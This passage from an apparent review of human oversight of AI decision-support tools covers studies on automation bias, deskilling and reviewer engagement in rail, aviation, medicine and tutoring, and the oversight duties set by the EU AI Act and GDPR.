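The extra steps also come when dispatchers are busiest. If each of the nine trains needs three 20-second checks, the checks take nine minutes, during which the German software would have produced nine rounds of recommendations. The dispatcher could save time by running the functions in sequence and checking only the result, but would then be back to approving a finished plan.

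Errors can also pass from one function to the next. If the first list omits a late train, that train gets no new route, and every later function that uses the list repeats the omission. If six functions in a row are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 89% of the time. However, the dispatcher has a chance to catch an error at each stage, which may more than make up for this. A fair test would give dispatchers the same simulated disruptions with planted errors, once with complete plans and once with small functions, and compare the errors caught, the delays and the time taken.

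Two related publications do not report such a test either. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official summary of work up to September 2025, describes AI agents that negotiate under a human "director", as well as protocols for measuring workload and trust. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (2026), Ließner, Renold and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the small-function proposal, tested a related system in a railway simulator. The system uses fixed rules to reserve track for trains a short time ahead, settle conflicts and prevent any train from waiting forever. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for local decisions and adjust some settings within limits.

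In all five simulated disruptions, trains blocked each other completely under the baseline, while the negotiation rules got every train through. The baseline was a stress test, so beating it is weak evidence of how the rules compare with a good optimiser. A simple first-come, first-served rule for settling conflicts shortened the total time in the four hard scenarios without making the system less robust. Rules that a dispatcher can follow may therefore reduce performance less than the two-train example suggests. But no dispatchers took part, and the simulator left out real signalling and timetable constraints.

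### Support that follows a pilot's reasoning

The aviation study mentioned earlier, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence from professionals. In it, 32 pilots chose where to land when they could not continue to their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway, flight time and remaining fuel. Some pilots also saw recommendations once an emergency began. Others saw yellow and red hints marking possible problems, also during normal flight, so that they could prepare for an emergency. Another group saw hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

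In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The software favoured nearby Hanover but did not account for other flights to Hamburg diverting there and filling it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
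| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots without AI did best in this scenario. Recommendations alone led to significantly more overreliance than the table without AI. The difference between recommendations and hints could easily be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that hints are safer.

The hints also influenced pilots without recommending anything. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore, although they considered the runways safe. A small function that marked some routes in red, for example, could influence dispatchers in the same way.

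The speed benefits depended on the situation. After an engine failure, pilots with hints and recommendations decided about two minutes sooner than those with only the table. In a medical emergency over the sea, they were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Many had already prepared a plan during normal flight and only needed the recommendation to confirm it. When Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and the versions did not differ significantly.

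Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was seeing all the information in one place, which even the version without AI offered. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Only three asked why it recommended a particular airport. Dispatchers would need the same kind of detail to know whether a list of affected trains includes late ones, which supports making each function's inputs and rules clear.

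Several pilots suggested showing a recommendation only after they had reached their own decision, a form of cognitive forcing. One compared this to a captain letting the first officer speak first, so that the first officer can point out the captain's mistakes. In interviews for his doctoral thesis, Zhang found that pilots would not trust an AI blindly but did not want to question every recommendation. He concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the decision process.

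Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, warn that people find it hard to use advice once they have settled on a plan. The clinicians in Nairobi had this difficulty after explaining their plan to the patient. Zhang and Reicherts suggest giving support when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it. On the railway, that could mean showing the optimiser's complete plan after the dispatcher has chosen a strategy but before they phone the signallers. This would also recover some of the performance lost by splitting the optimiser.

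### Evidence for and against a person's own idea

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the software shows evidence for and against it. The software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. A dispatcher could ask about sending a freight train south and learn that this would add 14 minutes but keep the northern route free for a commuter train.

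Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with house prices. For each feature of a house, their software calculates a weight of evidence:

weight = log( *P*(feature if the hypothesis is true) / *P*(feature if it is false) )

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of other houses. Low-priced houses are then three times as likely to be old, so a house's being old supports the hypothesis that its price is low. If a third of all houses are low-priced, this evidence raises the probability of a low price from 33% to 60%.

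The researchers asked 302 online participants to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence about the AI's answer, but not the answer | 54% | 41% |
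| The evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Participants who saw evidence about all three prices also made slightly better probability estimates and took no longer. Compared with participants who saw the AI's answer, they agreed with about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also with about 7 fewer of every 100 right ones. At these rates, showing the evidence would produce more correct decisions only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. That threshold assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer chose the right price, and it would be higher if some chose another wrong one.

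Evidence can also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose the medium price.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Some participants had no AI, and others saw a recommendation, evidence or both. The evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against. This group had the largest average error, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Only 63% of them opened all the evidence in every round.

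Withholding the recommendation did not make people rely more on their own reasoning either. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics when describing how they had decided, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. The AI was right about roughly three people in four, close to the break-even point in the house-price experiment, so the lack of a clear benefit is not very surprising.

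One tool of this kind, GridOptions, is already in use in a control room. It gives power grid operators evidence for and against a range of possible actions, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). Grid operators and railway dispatchers may benefit more than the participants in these two experiments, because those participants had little information that the AI lacked. A dispatcher may know that a train's driver has to finish work at six, and can weigh that against the evidence on the screen.

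## Tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant for three months

A more active role might keep railway dispatchers attentive, but single-session experiments cannot show how people do a checking job after several months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who checked an AI system as part of their ordinary job for a three-month lecture period. The stakes were much lower than in a hospital or control room. A poor hint might confuse a student about statistics, and nobody had to intervene within seconds. But like many professional overseers, the tutors had other work and had to return to the task every week.

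The assistant was a chatbot that helped 159 students with weekly statistics exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum rate, the eight tutors would have read about 480 conversations in twelve weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and the tutors skipped most of them.

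Reviewing conversations afterwards makes such volumes manageable, but it comes too late to help the student who received a bad answer. It can help later students only if someone uses the feedback to change the assistant.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The team also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The team changed the interface in week 9.

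### Repetitive work with no visible result

Six tutors described the task as repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. One called it "like a chore". This differs from the vigilance decrement on a quiet display because the tutors always had something to read, although it was much the same each time.

The tutors were also unsure what they were supposed to achieve. One said in the first workshop that writing feedback felt "like giving an opinion". In the second workshop, the same tutor described judging similar behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Seven of the eight tutors did not know whether their feedback had any effect.

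The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they worked and found the workload manageable. But one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on.

### Oversight as a job

The researchers based their changes on a general model of good work from Parker and Knight's *The SMART model of work design* (2024). SMART stands for stimulating (varied work with problems to solve), mastery (a clear role and feedback), autonomous (control over decisions, methods and timing), relational (contact with colleagues and the people who benefit) and tolerable (no overload or conflicting demands). In a survey that followed 573 workers over time, each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, directly or indirectly. In a smaller sample of 108, some also correlated with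 managers' ratings of performance. Neither finding shows that people in better jobs catch more errors.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied the model to oversight. They held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer again themselves, then realised this was hopeless. The participants also discussed what would have helped and built paper prototypes.

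The researchers combined the results with the SMART model to produce twelve design considerations. The table gives an example of each from the grading task and a way it could affect attention. Neither the workshops nor the tutor study measured attention, so the effects in the last column are informed guesses.

| Consideration | Example | Possible effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | A mix of exercise types and answer lengths | Breaks the monotony |
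| Meaningfulness | A separate area for students who narrowly failed | Gives a reason to read closely |
| Understanding of the AI | Its average certainty for each type of exercise | Directs effort to its weak areas |
| Understanding of the role | A "change grading" button but no "accept" button | Discourages regrading everything |
| Feedback | Statistics that show the effect of a change | Shows that checking makes a difference |
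| Timing autonomy | Saving a test for later | Lets people tackle hard cases when they are rested |
| Method autonomy | Sorting and grouping tests | Keeps people interested, but they may avoid dull cases |
| Relationship to peers | Sharing unusual answers | Encourages people to look for oddities |
| Relationship to those affected | Adding comments for students | Reminds people that someone depends on the result |
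| Relationship to the AI | Discussing decisions with a human-like AI | May hold people's interest but bias their judgment |
| Role overload | An overview of results for each exercise | Helps people spend limited time where it matters |
| Role conflict | Asking the AI to re-evaluate instead of regrading by hand | Keeps people looking for errors instead of redoing the work |

Removing the "accept" button saved effort, but the university could no longer tell which grades someone had checked. The same problem arose with the runway assistant in Alicante.

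Motivation can also influence which errors people look for. One participant who focused on tests with full marks felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had graded too harshly and found the work more satisfying. An interface that made the work meaningful in this way might help people catch unfair fails but leave them overlooking undeserved passes.

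Autonomy has been easier to study in the laboratory. In the simulated drone-oversight experiment *Give Me a Choice* (2024), 274 people each faced ten critical situations in which an AI left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. People with only one option performed better, because the AI was always right. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over time. A designer who looked only at performance would choose the single option, but then the overseer could not correct the AI when it was wrong.

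### Six changes in week nine

The tutors used the new interface for about three weeks.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them select chats by criteria such as length | Seven of eight valued the control, though the work stayed repetitive |
| Save for later | Stored a chat for another time | Said little about it; one used it to get guidance from colleagues |
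| Feedback inbox | Delivered comments on the feedback they had written | Valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Peer sharing | Posted a chat and a comment where all tutors could see them | Felt more of a sense of community |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to the student, who could not reply | Found it a more direct way to intervene, but it created little connection |
| Revised AI prompt | Used their feedback to make explanations shorter and hints less revealing | Welcomed a visible change but remained unsure of their impact |

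The filter made the task more stimulating, but it could leave some errors unseen. Suppose students have 100 long and 100 short conversations in a week, and five of each contain a serious mistake. Tutors who read 40 random conversations that week will come across two mistakes on average. Tutors who read 40 long ones will also come across two on average, but they will never see a kind of mistake that occurs only in short conversations. The lecturer could avoid this by choosing two of each tutor's five conversations at random and letting the tutor choose the other three.

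The tutors had already been exchanging anonymised chats through private channels, so peer sharing met an existing need. A built-in page at least lets the university control who sees the chats. Faas and colleagues point out that closer contact between tutors and students would also expose more of what individual students write.

Tutors' questionnaire answers did not always match what they said in the discussions. They spoke warmly about the new contact with colleagues, yet all but one gave the task the same relational rating as before or a lower one. The researchers suggest that peer sharing made tutors more aware of what the task still lacked. A simpler explanation may be the wording of the two questions, which were whether the results of the task significantly affected other people's lives and whether the task gave tutors a chance to get to know others. Tutors already met these colleagues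 every week, so a page for sharing odd chats with them would not necessarily change either answer.

Ratings of mastery, by contrast, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth, although in the second workshop all eight still expressed uncertainty about their impact. The questions on mastery covered clear goals and feedback on the tutor's own performance, which the inbox could improve, but not whether the assistant had changed.

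The questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between the oversight task and the rest of the tutoring job. The stimulation questions covered thinking, difficult problems and variety of skills, but a task can require a lot of thinking and still be boring. An employer who relied on such a questionnaire could miss the tutors' main complaint.

### When feedback changes nothing

Faas and colleagues argue that when overseers cannot see how their interventions affect the system and the people subject to it, their missing sense of impact is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". The tutors were largely right to doubt their impact. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before students saw changes based on it, so the team used it only once, in week 9. Until then, the tutors had almost no causal power over the assistant, and a screen showing otherwise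 would have misled them.

This part of the argument does not depend on sample size, because no display can show an effect that does not exist. It is less convincing for the last three weeks, when there was an effect. The interface could have shown the old answer beside the new one, with the tutor's comment that prompted the new answer. None of the six changes did this, so the interface may have caused some of the remaining uncertainty.

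The researchers similarly argue that when the goal is unclear, an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Suppose one tutor thinks hints should reveal less and another thinks struggling students need more help. The revised prompt made hints less revealing, which the first tutor would see as fixing a fault and the second as introducing one. More feedback from both would not resolve the disagreement.

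Without an agreed standard, the study also could not measure what share of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether the more engaged tutors were better overseers. It had only eight tutors and no comparison group, and six changes were made in the same week, so it cannot separate the features' effects from each other or from those of novelty and the approaching end of term. Its detailed account of what made the work unpleasant is more useful than its evidence for any particular remedy.

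Several tutors valued what they learned from the assistant's answers, so making the review work more instructive has some appeal. But the researchers warn that overseers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards. For example, a tutor who picks up the assistant's way of explaining probability may no longer notice its flaws.

### Quick approvals in professional work

A year-long study of cancer specialists suggests that review can become less thorough even when the stakes are high. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced software to draft radiation treatment plans, which must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while protecting healthy tissue. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly.

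Some staff became uneasy after a few months. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers saw one planner, who normally produced three or four candidate plans by hand, stop at one or two after seeing the software's plan. That could be carelessness or a sensible use of time, since the plans remained acceptable. By month 9, at least three planners said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. A couple of them took longer than they used to when planning without the software in a workshop, but this was an informal exercise. The study relies mostly on self-reports and does not count errors caught or missed.

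Software developers also approve more without looking as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step to supervising the agent, which doesn't necessarily make oversight worse. The reported figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

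Unlike the tutors, developers can influence the result before a coding agent starts. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its code. They found the code hard to review, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests give quick feedback, but they can't show that code is correct beyond what they cover.

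### Whether skills fade

An overseer who loses the skill to do a task alone will find it harder to notice when the AI does it badly. The best measurements of such a loss come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the live video. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues that followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In examinations done without AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign AI at random, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

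Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
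|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after the AI. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

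Another difference is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that keeps its AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as those in Poland. Neither comparison measured how often doctors found growths that the AI had missed, which matters most for oversight.

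Some of the cancer specialists tried to keep their skills by making one plan a week without the software. Members of one team guessed what the software would propose before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. This resembles cognitive forcing, but the team chose to do it and seems to have enjoyed it. One specialist treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case without the AI.

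The researchers also added a log, shown beside the software's predictions, of which colleagues had changed earlier plans, when and why. The log could reveal facts missing from the software's data, such as a patient's visa limiting the choice of treatment. Staff said it helped them resist following the software blindly. The researchers kept the log from management and separate from performance data so that it would not be used for surveillance.

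## What European law requires of the interface and the overseer

Keeping overseers attentive and skilled takes staff time, which an organisation may prefer to use for other work. The EU's AI Act will make some of this effort a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses it at work.

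### Article 14, clause by clause

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the software or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider of recruiting software could make it hide its ranking until the recruiter has looked at some applicants, or could specify in the instructions how much time the employer should allow for each application.

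The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to the nurse with the risk score.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the score uses blood pressure and cannot detect a loose cuff |
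| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs (automation bias) | Knows that a low score can draw attention away from a patient who looks ill |
| 4(c) | Interpret outputs correctly | Reads "70%" as the risk of deterioration within twelve hours, not as how ill the patient is |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Can set the score aside and call a doctor anyway |
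| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can have a faulty score switched off while the ward relies on its usual checks |

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions. Clauses (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, and clauses (d) and (e) to causal power. Clause (b) comes closest to self-control, but an overseer can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. No clause concerns whether overseers want to reduce the risk or have time to do so. A nurse with thirty seconds per patient could therefore have all five abilities and still miss a wrong score.

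The stop clause is easier to apply to a machine than to a recruiting dashboard. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where a working group on recruitment found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that do not act in real time. If an employer switches off a faulty ranking system halfway through filling a vacancy, the applicants already rejected stay rejected unless someone reopens their files.

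Only the fifth paragraph prescribes a specific check, and there is no comparable rule for nurses or recruiters. At least two competent people must separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera, before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

### The deployer's duties

Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An organisation where managers discourage overrides, as some did in the Polish employment offices, would probably breach this duty. "Support" could include enough time for review, but neither article mentions time, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational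 chart as sufficient evidence of oversight.

Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the system. Deployers must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what the software records, these logs could show how often recruiters overrode a ranking, but not whether they were right to override it.

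### Which systems the law covers, and from when

Neither article applied yet in December 2026. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

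| System | Route into the law | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that prioritises emergency patients without assessing them clinically | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deterioration score that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Regulated product (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
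| Software that adjusts traffic lights | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in aviation and rail | Sector laws (Annex I, Section B) | Not directly |

The postponement may last longer in practice for products already on sale. A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy ranking software in 2029 that is exempt because the provider launched it in 2026. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

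The European Commission gives automated matching and ranking tools as an example of high-risk AI use in recruitment. An employer cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that the classification depends on whether the tool materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, and scoring a candidate's suitability normally involves profiling.

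A nursing tool can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through its use in emergency care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* covers emergency departments and emergency calls, including software that monitors a call and helps the call-taker judge its urgency. The second is as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A deterioration score for general wards would be high-risk in this way if it needs such an assessment, which EU device rules usually require for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only suggests wording for a nurse's notes might not meet either condition.

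The Omnibus could also weaken Article 14 for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it may limit AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to provide competent staff with authority.

In road traffic, the law covers safety components, which are parts that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes a system that adjusts traffic lights among these components but excludes one that only analyses traffic flow. Software that reports road incidents to an operator, like that in the Georgia Tech experiments, could be covered or excluded.

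The Commission's examples from electricity grids show how hard this line is to draw. They exclude software that warns a control room of a likely outage, partly because a wrong warning does not itself cause one. This reasoning applies to false alarms, but not to outages that the software misses when operators have come to rely on it. The examples also include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions, but exclude one that detects them for an operator to check. These examples come from draft guidelines, which the Commission may still change.

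For aviation and rail, the AI Act works through sector laws. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14. Those requirements do not include the deployer's duties in Article 26, though air traffic controllers already need licences and training under aviation law. The AI Act also amended the EU's rail interoperability directive. AI that gives recommendations to German train dispatchers may not count as a safety component, because separate hard-wired systems block unsafe movements.

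### When a person's involvement counts under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a decision. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

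Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who didn't open any applicant's details, like some participants in the Graz experiment, would probably not meet that standard.

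In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a suitability score that largely determines who an employer invites to interview, although the court did not rule on recruitment.

The practical advice in the EDPS's September 2025 paper is consistent with this, though the paper does not interpret the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is acting autonomously and to organise oversight accordingly.

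### The supervisor's advice on oversight

The paper examines twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that explanations improve it, that people and machines do better together, and that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A system may not hand over a case even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers built in a way to do so. Organisations also assume that overseers can make up for a poor system, which can lead them to test the software less thoroughly.

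Overseers may also lack authority or put other goals first. When the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also cites a study by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 human resources and lending professionals. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Training people to recognise automation bias would not change that priority.

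The EDPS recommends several measures:

- **Review time:** Allow enough for the judgment involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows an offence.
- **Training:** Show overseers cases in which the system failed and how to respond, and tell them which kind of error does more harm. Research suggests that experiencing failures in training reduces automation bias.
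- **Explanation:** Give reasons for each output. Where the stakes are high and people have no easy way to judge a decision themselves, models that they can follow, such as decision trees, have clear advantages.
- **Interface:** Avoid overload and oversimplified language, and watch for details such as colours that encourage quick acceptance.

Most of this is sensible but too general to check. The advice on training is more specific, since an inspector could ask which failures the overseers had practised on.

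The EDPS also suggests having a second person review critical decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the second always agrees with the first, the catch rate stays at 60%. Even separate reviewers tend to miss the same errors if both see the AI's answer first.

### Awareness of automation bias without a catch rate

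Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not specify what share of the system's errors overseers must catch or prescribe a test. A provider might argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual are enough, although participants in Graz who were warned checked more but did not make significantly better choices. The Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but not the accuracy of the system and its overseer together.

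The first paragraph may demand more, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". An authority could argue that oversight that misses most errors is not effective, even if the overseers understand automation bias well. Nobody can know whether courts will agree until the article applies.

A single minimum catch rate for everyone would be a poor requirement for several reasons. The rate depends on how difficult the errors are, so a provider could pass by testing with obvious ones. An overseer who rejected 80% of all outputs at random would also meet an 80% minimum while creating many new errors. For a ranking of applicants, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. The legal working group at Dagstuhl pointed out that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgment. On a hospital ward, for example, someone would have to decide how many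 needless calls to a doctor are acceptable to prevent one missed deterioration.

These objections apply more to setting a fixed minimum than to requiring measurement. The law could require providers to measure the catch rate and the false override rate on realistic cases, as joint testing does, report both, and let each field decide what rates are acceptable. Without these figures, an authority that inspects training records and override buttons still cannot tell whether the oversight works. The EDPS itself calls for standardised metrics.

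Langer and colleagues report proposals from Dagstuhl for measures at four levels:

| Level | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, costs, overall success |
| Overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental workload |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
| Tools that support oversight | How easy they are to interpret, how well they help detect errors |

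Comparing performance with and without oversight is the most useful of these measures for judging compliance, because it includes both the errors overseers remove and those they add. Knowledge and workload can help explain a poor result, but good scores on them would not show that overseers catch errors.

Airports already measure how often screeners catch threats during ordinary work. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and screeners learn at once whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the method mainly for keeping people attentive. An employer could similarly add invented applicants with wrong scores to a recruiter's list. On a ward, a fictional alert could draw a nurse away from a real patient, so a simulator would be safer. The measured catch rate could also be higher than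 it would be without the added errors, because people detect errors better when they are more common.

Small organisations would struggle to measure a catch rate precisely. If overseers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. A provider could collect enough cases across many customers, but it would benefit from choosing easy errors, so an authority would need to see how it selected them.

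Technical standards could settle such details. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The consultancy ADVISORI's *Article 14 AI Act* names EN 18229-1 as the coming European standard for human oversight. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been working on guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, but a provider that followed it would get the same presumption only if the EU recognised it as a harmonised standard.
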